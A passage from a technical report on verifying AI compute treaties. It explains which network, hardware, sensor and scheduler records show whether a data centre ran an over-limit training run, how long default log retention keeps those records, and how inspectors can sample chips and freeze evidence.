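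Inference involves no pooling, so much less data passes between copies. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the difference in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, using two servers with two A100 chips each. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB a second during training runs of two models and about 10 kB a second during text inference. Image generation, the most demanding kind of inference they tried, peaked at around 700 kB a second.

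But their models fit on one or two chips. In production, a single copy of a large model may span dozens of chips, which exchange a lot of data even during inference. An inspector therefore has to look at traffic between copies, which requires knowing which chips formed each copy.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also caution that reinforcement learning may not fit the pattern. But it should leave a different trace. If separate chips generate the answers, they need updated weights from the training chips. In the example, that would mean repeatedly sending 0.4 TB to each generating copy, which an ordinary inference service doesn't need to do.

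### Port counters and fabric logs

Flow logging often misses all the traffic on back-end networks. Many of these networks use InfiniBand, a type of network built for supercomputers, whose switches don't normally produce NetFlow records. Others use a version of Ethernet adapted for the same job, whose switches can produce sFlow samples if the operator configures them to. In both cases, the network cards move data directly between the memories of different machines, so logging software in the server's operating system doesn't record the packets.

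Operators watch the back-end network closely for faults, because one bad cable can slow an entire run. Each port counts the data it sends and receives, the errors it detects and the time it spends waiting to send. A monitoring program copies these counts into a database every few seconds or minutes. On an InfiniBand network, the subnet manager finds the connected devices and sets the routes between them. Its logs can show which network cards joined or left the network and when links failed. The cards have permanent identifiers, so an inspector can compare the logs with the hardware inventory.

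Like averaged power readings, stored counter readings don't show the rhythm of training. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, the monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, so the rapid bursts appeared as a flat line at about 2 GB a second. In the example, each port would appear to send a steady 4.2 GB a second.

The totals survive, and they give an independent check on the length of the run. If each chip sends 20 GB per step, a port that sent 10.8 million GB in a month had enough traffic for

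10.8 million ÷ 20 = 540,000 steps,

which is the full length of the example run. Traffic within each copy also passes through these ports, so an inspector who doesn't subtract it will count too many steps. Some switches add up the corrections themselves, which roughly halves what each chip has to send. The inspector therefore needs the model's layout and the network's settings, as well as the number of tokens per step, before turning a port total into FLOP.

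Port counters are especially useful when the scheduler has no record of a job. If an administrator trained a model for 65 hours on 1,250 servers that were supposedly out for repairs, each chip's port would have sent nearly 1,000 TB. Repairs and network tests don't normally produce that much traffic on 10,000 ports at once.

A counter on a live switch can also cover a longer period than the database because it holds the total since its last reset, which may have been months ago. It is volatile evidence because a restart or a single command can set it back to zero. InfiniBand's older 32-bit data counters stop at about 17 GB, which the example run would reach in four seconds, so the operator needs to save the 64-bit counters.

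The operator controls all these readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own software monitor "trivially spoofable", because it ran on the machines it was checking. Counters on the switches are harder to falsify consistently, since every cable has a port at each end and the two counts should nearly agree.

### When the run spans several sites

An operator could divide the example run among eleven sites with about 909 chips each. Each site would stay just under the draft treaties' limit for the month, and its scheduler logs, power readings and hardware inventory would be consistent with a legal run.

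The sites would still have to pool their corrections. If they did so at every step, each site would send about 1.45 TB every 4.8 seconds, an average of 2.4 Tbit/s. That would fill 24 links of 100 Gbit/s, which is a lot for one site, but a company with its own fiber could provide them. Google said in its 2023 Gemini report that it had trained its largest model across several data centers, with the sites synchronized.

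DiLoCo needs much less communication because each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before all the sites average their changes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested it between their two servers with an exchange every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still appeared as regular spikes of 150 to 200 MB a second. An alarm for sustained bursts above 1 MB a second detected them.

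With the same interval, each of the eleven sites in the example would send 1.45 TB every 40 minutes, which would take about two minutes over a 100 Gbit/s link. Over the month, flow records at each site's edge would show 1,080 outgoing transfers of equal size, matched by incoming transfers of the same size. Scheduled backups can be just as regular, but they mostly move data in one direction.

The other sites' records matter because a transfer can leave a record at both ends, so deleting one site's records can leave the other's intact. All the sites also continue from the same weights after each exchange, so a checkpoint from any of them could expose the shared run. A freeze that covers only the first suspected site lets the operator delete the evidence at the other ten. If the operator uses its own fiber, there may be no internet provider with a separate record of the traffic.

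### What a network tap would add

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, for example by splitting off some of the light in an optical fiber. Stock exchanges already use taps, as *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* notes, and one exchange network in Frankfurt has 60 devices that copy and time-stamp its traffic. In the designs for AI treaties, the operator keeps the copied traffic and the verifier receives only fingerprints of it.

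Flow records show that 2.8 TB left the building, but tapped traffic could show whether the data was a model and which one. According to Cankaya, a tap on the link to the outside would capture training scripts, scheduler commands, users' prompts and the model's answers. A tap on the storage network would capture datasets and checkpoints, and a tap between the chips would capture gradients. If the traffic is encrypted, the operator would also have to keep the keys.

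A tap's location determines what it can detect. A tap on the outside link makes it harder to get the results of a hidden training run out unnoticed, but *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* acknowledges that it doesn't directly reveal the run. To observe the training itself, a verifier needs taps on the back-end and storage networks, or around all the chips that take part in the run.

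Keeping the outside traffic is affordable. The example chatbot service produces 173 TB of it a day, and storing one day's worth costs about $4,000 a month at the rate used above for checkpoints. The example training run would produce about 108 million TB of back-end traffic over the month, which would cost roughly $2.5 billion a month to store, compared with $14.4 million for the chips.

Cankaya therefore expects taps inside the data center to record random samples. He estimates that these taps would cost 0.2% to 1.5% of the price of the data center, and that taps on the outside links would cost less than 0.01%. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also allows the operator to regenerate the traffic instead of storing it. For training, that means repeating the computation exactly, which can cause slowdowns.

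By late 2026, the hardware for AI data centers had reached bench testing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention prototypes by Ulyssean in 2025 and Amodo in 2026. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes a test of fingerprinting on a 400 Gbit/s link, which carries up to 50 GB a second. The test used artificial traffic. A 32-core server kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or larger, at least with the faster algorithms, but fell behind with the smallest packets. A more compact network processor reached only about 162 Gbit/s. Amodo Design thinks a server on every link is unlikely to be acceptable when a verifier has to cover more than 10,000 links, and expects some plans to need purpose-built chips.

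Copper cables, which connect many chips within a rack, are harder to tap because a splitter can't divide an electrical signal the way it divides light. Cankaya expects the equipment for copper to take at least a year to reach manufacturing, with help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters. Even with the traffic between chips captured, confirming from it that a cluster ran only the work its operator declared is an open problem, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

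## What do hardware inventories and maintenance records show?

A hardware inventory shows how much computing a site's chips could have done, which limits the size of any training run there, but it doesn't show what the chips did. Inspectors can check the inventory against the chips in the building even if the operator has wiped its logs, and the operator would have to explain any that were missing.

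### What the register holds

Operators keep an asset register so that technicians can find a broken machine among thousands and accountants can track what the equipment is worth. The layout varies by site. This invented entry describes one of the 1,250 servers in the example cluster.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Server | gpu0417, with its serial number |
| Location | Hall B, rack 53, second from the bottom |
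| AI chips | Eight H100s, with a serial number for each |
| Network cards | Eight, with their permanent identifiers |
| Installed | 12 November |
| Repairs | 5 March: chip 5 failed, technician fitted a spare; 9 March: old chip returned under warranty |
| Removed | Blank |

Repair records can also help confirm why a job ended. The scheduler recorded that job 48211 ended at 23:27 on 4 March because a server broke down, and one of the job's servers was repaired the next day. If the scheduler's database were missing, the repair ticket would still give inspectors a date to ask about.

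Many hardware inventories record only the current state. When a technician moves a server, the new location replaces the old one, so a freeze has to cover the change history and backups as well as the current inventory.

### A ceiling that doesn't depend on the logs

The most that a site could have computed is

maximum FLOP = chips × peak speed × time installed.

Setting utilization to 100% in the size formula gives a ceiling on the computation a cluster could have done. Shavit makes the same generous assumption when he works out how many chips a verifier has to inspect. For the example cluster, the 30-day ceiling is 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 5.2 × 10^25 in an 8-bit format, and editing the scheduler logs doesn't change either number.

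At this size the ceiling is far above the draft treaties' limit of 10^24 FLOP, so the operator could have exceeded that limit. The ceiling can still show that an account is incomplete. If a checkpoint and its token count imply a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP in those 30 days, the listed chips can't have done all of it. Either the register leaves out some chips or part of the training took place elsewhere.

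The maximum computation a site's hardware could have done can show that a small site stayed under the limit. One H100 at full 8-bit speed does at most 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days, so reaching the limit in that time would take 193 of them. Over a year, 16 would be enough. The installation and removal dates therefore matter as much as the number of chips.

An inventory also needs to identify the chip model correctly. An A100, the generation before the H100, has less than a third of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. An operator that listed its H100s as A100s would understate its maximum computing capacity by more than two thirds, even if it reported the correct number of chips.

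### Records that other people hold

An operator can edit its own register in minutes, but the companies that sold, shipped, repaired or guarded the equipment have records too.

| Record | What it can confirm | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices, bills of lading, customs filings | How many servers someone bought and where they went | Seller, carrier, customs authority |
| Receiving logs | When the servers arrived | Operator or warehouse |
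| Warranty returns | Serial numbers of failed parts and their replacements | Manufacturer or server builder |
| Network topology files | Which network cards the back-end network connected | Operator |
| Management-controller queries | Which parts a server detects inside itself | Operator, by querying the server |
| Door logs and camera footage | Who entered, and what left through the loading dock | Building operator or landlord |

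In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe a paperwork check that traces a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final building. They rate this check low in effectiveness, because companies can forge documents and hide behind shell companies, and they rate on-site inspection high. Wasil and colleagues point out that customs records also miss chips that a country makes for itself.

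Shipping papers also list everything that ever arrived, but an inspector needs to know what is there now. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general US record-keeping rules for exports don't require inventory logs. Only certain approved data centers abroad have to keep them and report twice a year.

Warranty return records may be the most useful documents in the table for investigating a suspected training run, because the manufacturer has its own copy and each record identifies individual chips.

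### What counts as seeing a chip

Several verification papers propose roughly the same physical check. Scher and Thiergart propose that countries declare their data centers and keep a registry of each chip's owner and location. Inspectors would then visit to confirm that a random sample of the chips is present. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), inspectors name the chips by their unique identifiers, the operator provides access, and the inspectors check them for signs of tampering. Shavit adds that an operator who doesn't want inspectors in the building could remove the servers' storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site.

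A recent criminal case shows how such a check can fail. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with diverting Nvidia-based servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they staged thousands of non-working replicas for auditors after the real servers had left. Before a government inspection, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 and that Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges.

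An inspector who read only the stickers could have examined every replica in that warehouse and concluded that nothing was missing. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment works and to check the labels for tampering. For stronger proof, they suggest switching the chip on and having it authenticate itself with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips protect this key well enough to stop a capable state from extracting it and using it to pass off another chip as the original.

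The warehouse's surveillance cameras had recorded the two men at work. Camera systems commonly record over their oldest footage, so the freeze should explicitly include surveillance footage.

### How many chips to examine

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the registered chips is missing or swapped, and the inspectors examine *n* chips at random. The chance of finding at least one bad chip is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

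With 5% missing and 59 chips examined, that is

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%.

| Share missing or swapped | Chips in the example cluster | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 500 | 59 |
| 2% | 200 | 149 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |

A cautious inspector would use the 2% row here, because 200 chips at full 8-bit speed could just reach the limit in a month. The required sample depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site, so detecting the same 200 missing chips takes a much larger sample in a large cluster than in a small one. In a cluster of 100,000, they would be 0.2% of the total, and inspectors would have to examine about 1,500 chips. Shavit guesses that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, including for tampering. At that pace, a team of five would need about seven working days to check 149 chips.

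It is tempting to save time by opening a few servers and checking all the chips inside, but this ruins the arithmetic. Chips usually leave a site in whole servers. If 5% of the servers are gone and the inspectors open eight, they will have examined 64 chips, but their chance of picking a missing server is only

1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 34%.

The 59 chips should therefore come from 59 different servers.

The choice of list matters even more, because an operator that sold 500 chips could delete them from its register, and every chip the inspectors then picked from that register would be in its place. The sample has to come from a list that the operator can't secretly edit, such as the manufacturer's sales records or a register the operator filed under the treaty before the accusation. To find unregistered chips, inspectors pick rack positions at random and check that the chips there appear on the list.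 Neither test detects chips in another building, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats hidden data centers as a separate problem.

One missing chip doesn't prove cheating, because chips fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year, which would be about four a month in the example cluster. Chips seem to fail more often in large training runs. In 2024, Meta reported more than 100 interruptions from faulty GPUs in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, an annual rate of over 4%, though a fault doesn't always mean a replacement. Even at that rate, the example cluster would lose only around 35 chips a month. An operator that blamed breakdowns for 500 missing chips would therefore need the return papers to prove it.

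### Fixing the count before anything moves

The 200 chips in the table fit in 25 servers, which one truck can carry. Thousands of chips can also be moved within weeks. The Justice Department alleges that about $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At a rough price of $400,000 for an eight-chip server, that is about 10,000 chips, the size of the example cluster. Those servers were in boxes, so removing servers from the racks of a working data center would take longer, but inspectors still could not safely wait a week.

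The treaty's own register may not show recent movements, because the book-site draft allows 90 days between updates. The operator should therefore hand over a dated copy of its register as soon as the freeze takes effect, before anyone chooses which chips to inspect. Otherwise, the operator could learn which chips the inspectors want to see and borrow them from another site. An exit ban like the one in Article X makes the copy more reliable, because equipment that was there at the start of the freeze should still be there when the inspectors arrive.

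Seals and cameras can keep the count valid after that. A broken tamper-evident seal shows that someone opened a rack or server, though the seal can't prevent it. Avellar and Grunewald describe how nuclear inspectors place cameras in housings that reveal tampering. For data centers, they suggest positioning each camera within view of another and adding laser scanners that detect when something crosses a boundary, because an operator could replace a live video feed with an AI-generated one. Inspectors can also ask the staff on screen to do something unexpected, to test whether the feed is live. Few sites would have this equipment when an accusation comes, so at first the freeze would have to rely on the building's existing cameras and door logs.

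Avellar and Grunewald also propose a test that needs no visit. The authority names a few chips by serial number, and the owner must send them to a nearby embassy or trade office by a short deadline, such as 24 to 48 hours. A chip that has gone abroad is hard to bring back in that time. The test works less well during a freeze, because pulling out a chip wipes its memory.

Ordinary repairs can also remove evidence. When a drive fails, a technician replaces it and either returns the old one to the manufacturer or shreds it. Many operators prefer shredding for security reasons. The old drive may still hold readable pieces of a deleted checkpoint. A dishonest operator could report healthy drives as failed and have them shredded under its normal procedure, with the usual paperwork. The order should therefore stop returns and shredding, and require the operator to lock up the removed parts and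 record where each came from. Repairs can continue with spare parts. Manufacturers often charge customers who don't return a failed part on time, so somebody will have to arrange an extension or pay the fee.

### Counters inside the equipment

Chips, drives and servers store some totals about their own operation. These totals are coarse, but inspectors can read them even if the monitoring database is empty. The table is based on Nvidia's documentation for its management tools and the published standards for drives (NVMe) and management controllers (IPMI).

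| Counter | After a restart |
|---|---|
| Energy used by the GPU | Starts again from zero when the driver reloads |
| GPU memory errors since the driver loaded | Starts again from zero |
| Lifetime GPU memory errors | Survives |
| Data written to the drive, hours powered on, number of power cycles | Survives |
| Management controller's event log | Survives, but has limited space, and an administrator can clear it |

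The energy counter is the most urgent one to save, because a restart would erase it. If an H100 draws 600 watts on average for 30 days, its counter rises by 432 kWh. An idle chip at 70 watts would add about 50 kWh. Readings from ten thousand chips would distinguish the chips that were busy that month from those that were idle. Restarts are routine after a breakdown, so a counter may cover only the last few days.

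Each storage drive keeps a running total of the data written to it, and deleting a file doesn't reduce that total. The drives' totals would therefore still include the example run's 2,016 TB of hourly saves after the training program had deleted most of them. An inspector who adds up the totals for all the storage drives can tell whether they have written enough data for 720 saves, although the totals will also include other people's files and any duplicate copies that the storage system makes.

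A drive's lifetime total doesn't show when the activity happened, so the inspector needs an earlier reading to subtract from it. If the drive was new when the operator installed it, the asset register gives the installation date, when the total was close to zero. Another reason to keep the drives that technicians have replaced is that each one holds part of the combined total.

Someone with the right tools can falsify even the counters that survive. In 2025, buyers found that used Seagate hard disks were being sold as new with their running hours reset to zero. A second log inside the disks, which the sellers had apparently overlooked, still showed their real age. Inspectors should read every such log on a device before they shut down any servers to examine the chips.

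## How soon does routine deletion erase the logs?

Software deletes most logs and measurements in an AI data center on a schedule that an administrator set during installation or left at the default. Some last only minutes, while a Slurm cluster keeps its main job record indefinitely unless somebody sets a limit. The table lists default retention periods, roughly from shortest to longest.

| Record | Default retention period | What removes it |
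|---|---|---|
| Chip memory | Until the job ends | The next job, a restart or a power cut |
| Slurm's list of active jobs | 300 seconds after a job ends | Age limit |
| Kubernetes events | 1 hour (3 hours in Red Hat's OpenShift) | Age limit |
| Sensor history in a building controller | 500 readings, or 5.2 days at one every 15 minutes | Overwriting |
| Prometheus metrics (measurements from chips and servers) | 15 days | Age limit |
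| Flow logs in Google Cloud's default log store | 30 days | Age limit |
| System logs in text files | 4 to 5 weeks | Limit on the number of files |
| Linux system journal | No fixed period, up to 4 GB per server | Size limit |
| Amazon's cloud audit history | 90 days | Age limit |
| Google Cloud's log of administrators' actions | 400 days | Age limit |
| Slurm's accounting database | Unlimited | Nothing, until an administrator sets an age limit |

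Large operators may not use these defaults, but the defaults still suggest which records an inspector should ask for first.

### Records that last minutes or hours

Slurm's control program keeps a list of current jobs in memory. It drops a finished job after 300 seconds by default, according to SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm. Edmon (2021), in *MinJobAge*, a post to the Slurm users' mailing list, reported that his cluster at Harvard had used 600 seconds for years. The extra five minutes would hardly help an inspector, and it matters much more whether the operator has switched on the accounting database. Without that database, Slurm may have no trace of a run five minutes after it ends, except a few lines in the control program's own log.

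Kubernetes deletes events, its brief notices about starting and stopping containers, after an hour unless the operator changes a setting in *kube-apiserver*. In a 2019 bug report, *kubernetes api-server event time to live needs to be increased*, a developer on the open-source cloud project StarlingX complained that an hour of events didn't give a clear picture of what had happened and suggested keeping them for 24 hours.

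Records sometimes remain after they expire, though. Red Hat's *Events older than 3 hr are not getting purged automatically in RHOCP4* describes a customer who still had events from 20 hours earlier, despite the three-hour limit. The events were slowing the customer's system down, and Red Hat closed the report without a fix. An inspector who arrives late should still ask for the events.

### How software decides what to delete

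The simplest rule for deleting logs is an age limit. Prometheus, a widely used monitoring program, deletes its measurements after 15 days unless the operator sets a different limit. It groups them into blocks that cover up to a tenth of the retention period, or a day and a half by default. It deletes a block only when everything in it has expired, so some measurements survive for more than 16 days. According to Prometheus' *Storage*, the cleanup can take another two hours. Prometheus keeps this database on a single machine, but an operator may also send copies to remote storage with a different limit.

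The Linux system journal, which collects messages from a server's programs, has a size limit instead. Debian's *journald.conf* sets it at a tenth of the file system, up to 4 GB. The journal usually keeps seven old files besides the current one and deletes the oldest to make room. With a 4 GB limit, a server that writes 50 MB a day would keep about 80 days of messages. If a faulty cable produced 100 KB of error messages a second, the journal would fill up in about 11 hours. So the server whose breakdown ended job 48211 may be one of the first to lose its messages from that night.

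Many sites also write system logs to ordinary text files. The usual log rotation settings on Debian and Red Hat systems start a new file every week and keep four old ones, which gives the four to five weeks in the table.

Building controllers often store sensor readings in a ring, where each new reading overwrites the oldest. The controllers covered in Distech Controls' *Histories Guide* (2022) hold 500 readings per history by default. At one reading every 15 minutes, 500 readings cover 125 hours, or 5.2 days. At one a minute, they cover just over eight hours. The operator can also set the controller to stop recording when the history is full, in which case the history may hold only the first five days after installation.

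Distech expects controllers to send their readings to a central computer, where the company considers 250,000 records per history acceptable. That would cover seven years at the 15-minute interval. An inspector needs to find out quickly whether the transfer was working, because if it wasn't, the only copy is on the controllers.

Software can also save space by averaging old readings. Amazon's CloudWatch monitoring service keeps readings taken less than a minute apart for only three hours. It keeps one-minute values for 15 days, five-minute values for 63 days and hourly values for 455 days. If a site averaged its power history in the same way, the 20-minute breakdown in the example run would eventually appear only as an hourly average of 9.7 MW instead of the usual 13 MW, the same as if a third of the chips had sat idle for the whole hour.

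### Why a 30-day log may last two hours

Operators often set both an age limit and a size limit, and the software applies whichever the logs reach first. On a busy system, this is usually the size limit.

For operators who switch on the Kubernetes audit log, Tenable's *CIS Kubernetes v1.9.0 Level 1 Master.audit*, which is based on a checklist from the Center for Internet Security, recommends keeping at least 30 days of logs. Trend Micro recommends keeping ten old files, or about 1 GB at 100 MB each.

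Suppose the example cluster follows both recommendations. Each of its 1,250 servers contacts the control program about every ten seconds to confirm that it is still working, which makes 125 requests a second. If the log records them all, at 1 KB each, it lasts

1 GB ÷ 125 KB per second = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours. The administrator could tell an inspector in good faith that the log goes back 30 days. A well-written audit policy skips these routine requests, and the same 1 GB then lasts much longer.

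Prometheus can lose data in the same way if the operator has set a size limit. Suppose the example cluster produces 200,000 readings a second at 2 bytes each. Fifteen days of readings take up about 518 GB, which fits within a limit of 600 GB. Then engineers investigating a fault increase the frequency from one reading every 15 seconds to one every second. Prometheus now writes 6 MB a second, so 600 GB holds only 28 hours of readings. Closely spaced readings tend to compress better, so the real figure might be somewhat higher. An operator that responded to an accusation by measuring everything more often could therefore accidentally delete the two weeks of readings the inspectors wanted.

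A minimum retention period doesn't always protect the logs. Siemens' *Concept of Deleting History Data* explains how its Desigo CC building management software frees database space. The operator sets a maximum age, such as three months, and a minimum, such as one month. When the database is 90% full, the software deletes everything older than the minimum. If that isn't enough and the operator has enabled an emergency step, it deletes another 10% of each kind of data, even if the data is newer than the minimum. Siemens warns that this step may break legal rules on keeping records.

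How soon that happens depends on the number of sensors and how often they report. The smaller of the two databases that Siemens supports holds 10 GB. At Siemens' figure of 57 bytes per reading, it would be 90% full after about 158 million readings. Five thousand sensors would produce that many in almost 11 months if they reported every 15 minutes, or in five and a half days if they reported every 15 seconds. The larger database holds 250 GB and would take 25 times as long to fill.

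Some products don't let the operator switch deletion off. According to an answer in a user forum thread, *What is the size limit for the internal historian storage?*, the industrial monitoring software Ignition Edge keeps seven days or ten million readings in its internal history, and nobody can change either limit. An operator under a preservation freeze would have to keep copying the readings elsewhere.

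### The database that deletes nothing until told to

Slurm's accounting database never deletes job records by default. SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf* gives the same default for records of server downtime, which would help inspectors check a claim that 1,250 servers were out for repairs. If a cluster has had accounting on since it opened and no retention limit has been set, an inspector could look up its first job.

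Once an administrator sets a maximum age for records, perhaps because the database has become slow, Slurm deletes the expired ones. It doesn't save a copy unless the administrator has also turned on archiving, which is off by default. Even with archiving on, Slurm puts the archive in /tmp unless the administrator chooses another directory, and many Linux systems regularly clear /tmp.

The age limit counts from the end of the job and can be set in months, days or hours. With a limit in months, Slurm deletes expired records at the start of each month. Job 48211 ended on 4 March, so with a one-month limit Slurm would keep its record during the cleanup on 1 April and delete it on 1 May. With a 12-hour limit, the record would be gone the next day.

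The totals for each user and account have their own age limit, so they may outlast the job record. If the operator tracked GPUs, an inspector might still learn from the totals that jhall used about 654,500 GPU-hours under lang-dev in early March. The job's name and the list of its servers would be gone.

Since version 26.05, administrators have also been able to delete stored batch scripts and environment variables while keeping the job records. Nielsen (2026) recommended the feature to other administrators in *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05* because these entries had previously piled up without limit. An operator that uses the feature could have a complete list of last year's jobs but no record of which programs they ran.

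### The clock for the example run

Suppose the last job of the 30-day example run has just ended, the chips start other work, and nobody intervenes. The next table shows how much of the run each record would still cover under the settings above. It includes both schedulers, though most clusters would use only one for a run like this.

| Record | When the run ends | After 1 hour | After 24 hours | After 5 days | After 30 days |
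|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip memory | Latest weights | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Slurm's list of active jobs | Last job | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Kubernetes events | Last hour | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Building controllers, 15-minute readings | Last 125 hours | Last 124 hours | Last 101 hours | Last 5 hours | Gone |
| Prometheus metrics | Last 15 days | Last 15 days | Last 14 days | Last 10 days | Gone |
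| Flow logs with a 30-day limit | Whole run | Nearly all | Last 29 days | Last 25 days | Gone |
| System logs in text files | Last 28 to 30 days | Last 28 to 30 days | Last 27 to 30 days | Last 23 to 30 days | Last 5 days at most |
| Slurm's accounting database | Whole run | Whole run | Whole run | Whole run | Whole run |

Whatever was in memory and all the Kubernetes events are gone within the first hour. Much less is deleted during the rest of the first day, so inspectors would lose few of these logs in the 24 hours that Article X allows before access. By the fifth day, the building controllers have almost nothing left from the run. After 30 days, the operator's own systems may hold little more than the accounting database, and a Kubernetes cluster has no such database.

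Some of the largest losses happen before the run ends. By the end, Prometheus has deleted its records of the first half of the run, and the controllers have overwritten their records of more than 80% of it.

The surviving readings could prove a violation as long as they covered at least 69 hours of the run, enough to reach the treaty limit. Prometheus would hold that much until about 12 days after the run ended, and the building controllers until about 56 hours after. After that, the readings left in each system would be consistent with a short, legal run, and inspectors would need other records to show that it had been longer.

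An innocent operator is worse off, because compute accounting has to cover nearly the whole month. With half the metrics gone by the last day, the operator would depend on its scheduler records from the start.

### What operators say they keep

AI companies rarely publish the retention settings of their training clusters, but their research papers give some idea of what they keep. In 2024, Meta's researchers analyzed failures using 11 months of job data from two clusters with a total of about 24,000 A100 chips. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and their colleagues published six months of job records from 2023, along with hardware measurements. Someone may have saved that data specially for research, so these papers don't show that either organization routinely keeps every log that long.

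Nielsen, an administrator at the Technical University of Denmark, suggests an initial limit of 2,000 days, about five and a half years, for keeping scripts and environment variables. He then lowers the limit in small steps so that the database doesn't have to delete too much at once. Keeping job records for years seems normal among administrators. A record takes up a few kilobytes, so a million jobs need only a few gigabytes.

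Metrics take up much more space than job records, and engineers seldom need last year's chip temperatures. A large operator therefore probably has old job records but only recent detailed metrics, though an inspector shouldn't count on either.

Cloud customers can also keep logs for longer than the provider's default period. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes Amazon's audit history as on by default and unalterable. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* explains that a customer has to set up separate storage to keep events for longer than 90 days. Flow logs that a customer switches on and sends to Amazon's CloudWatch never expire by default, whereas Google Cloud's default store deletes them after 30 days.

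### Routine deletion and deliberate destruction

All the losses on the example clock could happen without anybody wanting to hide anything, and US civil courts treat such losses differently from deliberate destruction. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of them. If the party was merely careless, the judge may do no more than needed to repair the harm.

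Once a preservation order is in force, an operator can no longer excuse deletion as routine. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by news publishers, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removed chats within 30 days after users deleted them. It objected on privacy grounds but had to suspend the deletion. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. Chat logs are not training records, but the order did require an AI company to switch off automatic deletion on a large scale.

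Deliberate destruction often leaves traces. A new age limit in Slurm takes effect only when the database program restarts or receives a signal to reload its settings, and the configuration file has a date. Distech Controls' software can record each change a user makes to a setting. When someone deletes measurements from Prometheus by command, the program first records the deletion in a separate file and leaves the data in place for a time. An inspector who arrives soon enough might recover the measurements and show that someone tried to delete them.

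A careful operator can make deliberate deletion look routine. Before starting a forbidden run, it could set every log's age limit to one day, so that the entries are deleted automatically. It could also fill a size-limited log with harmless messages until they push out the old entries. The inspector would then have to find out when the operator changed the settings or why the number of messages suddenly increased, and the records that would show this may have expired too.

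### What the law already requires

Several laws in force in late 2026 require AI developers to keep documents about their models, in some cases for ten years, but they don't clearly require developers to keep the logs a treaty inspector would want.

The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind chatbots, to prepare and update technical documentation that covers the model's design, its training time and the computation used. Providers outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy for ten years after the model goes on the EU market.

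The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, though most of the large Western developers signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories to the transparency chapter promise to keep the documentation, including older versions, for ten years after the model's release. The safety chapter covers the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Its signatories promise to keep descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least the same period.

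These documents summarize a training run. In 2036, a regulator might still read that the example model took 30 days and 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the provider had deleted the underlying job records in the first spring. The ten-year period also starts at the model's release, so it never starts for a secret model that stays inside the company.

The Act also sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk AI systems. It covers events that a system records while people are using it, not training, and the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

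California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their new models. If a developer removes confidential passages before publication, it must keep the full information for five years. The law doesn't require developers to keep training logs.

China's Cybersecurity Law may come closest to what an inspector needs, although it isn't specifically about AI. It requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. This requirement should cover many records of logins and outside connections at a Chinese data center. It is much less clear whether the requirement covers scheduler records or port counters on the back-end network.

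Tax and accounting rules may preserve evidence for longer than any default log setting. Companies commonly have to keep invoices, including those for electricity, hardware and rented chips, for several years.

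## What would halting the jobs cost, and when is it needed?

A preservation freeze can stop routine deletion while the chips keep working, so stopping the jobs is a separate decision. In most cases it seems best to have the operator save a checkpoint at once and let the job continue until inspectors arrive. The main exceptions are runs that would cross the treaty limit or finish before then.

### Four levels of intervention

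| Intervention | What it protects | What it destroys | What it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend deletion while jobs continue | Logs, measurements and checkpoints that still exist | Nothing directly, though the job keeps overwriting chip memory | Nothing, if there is enough storage |
| Save a checkpoint and pause the suspected job | The same, plus the model's latest state | Whatever was in memory but not in the checkpoint; the live power and network pattern | One job |
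| Stop all training but keep serving customers | The latest state of every model in training, if each job saves first | The same, for every training job | Research and training, including that of uninvolved tenants |
| Power down the site | The contents of the drives, against further changes | All memory, some counters, and possibly access to encrypted drives | Everything |

Suspending deletion is cheap because storage costs so little compared with chips, but it doesn't protect checkpoints that were already deleted. A drive may still hold their data until something overwrites it, and the example run writes 67 TB of new checkpoints a day. The operator should therefore send new checkpoints to other drives.

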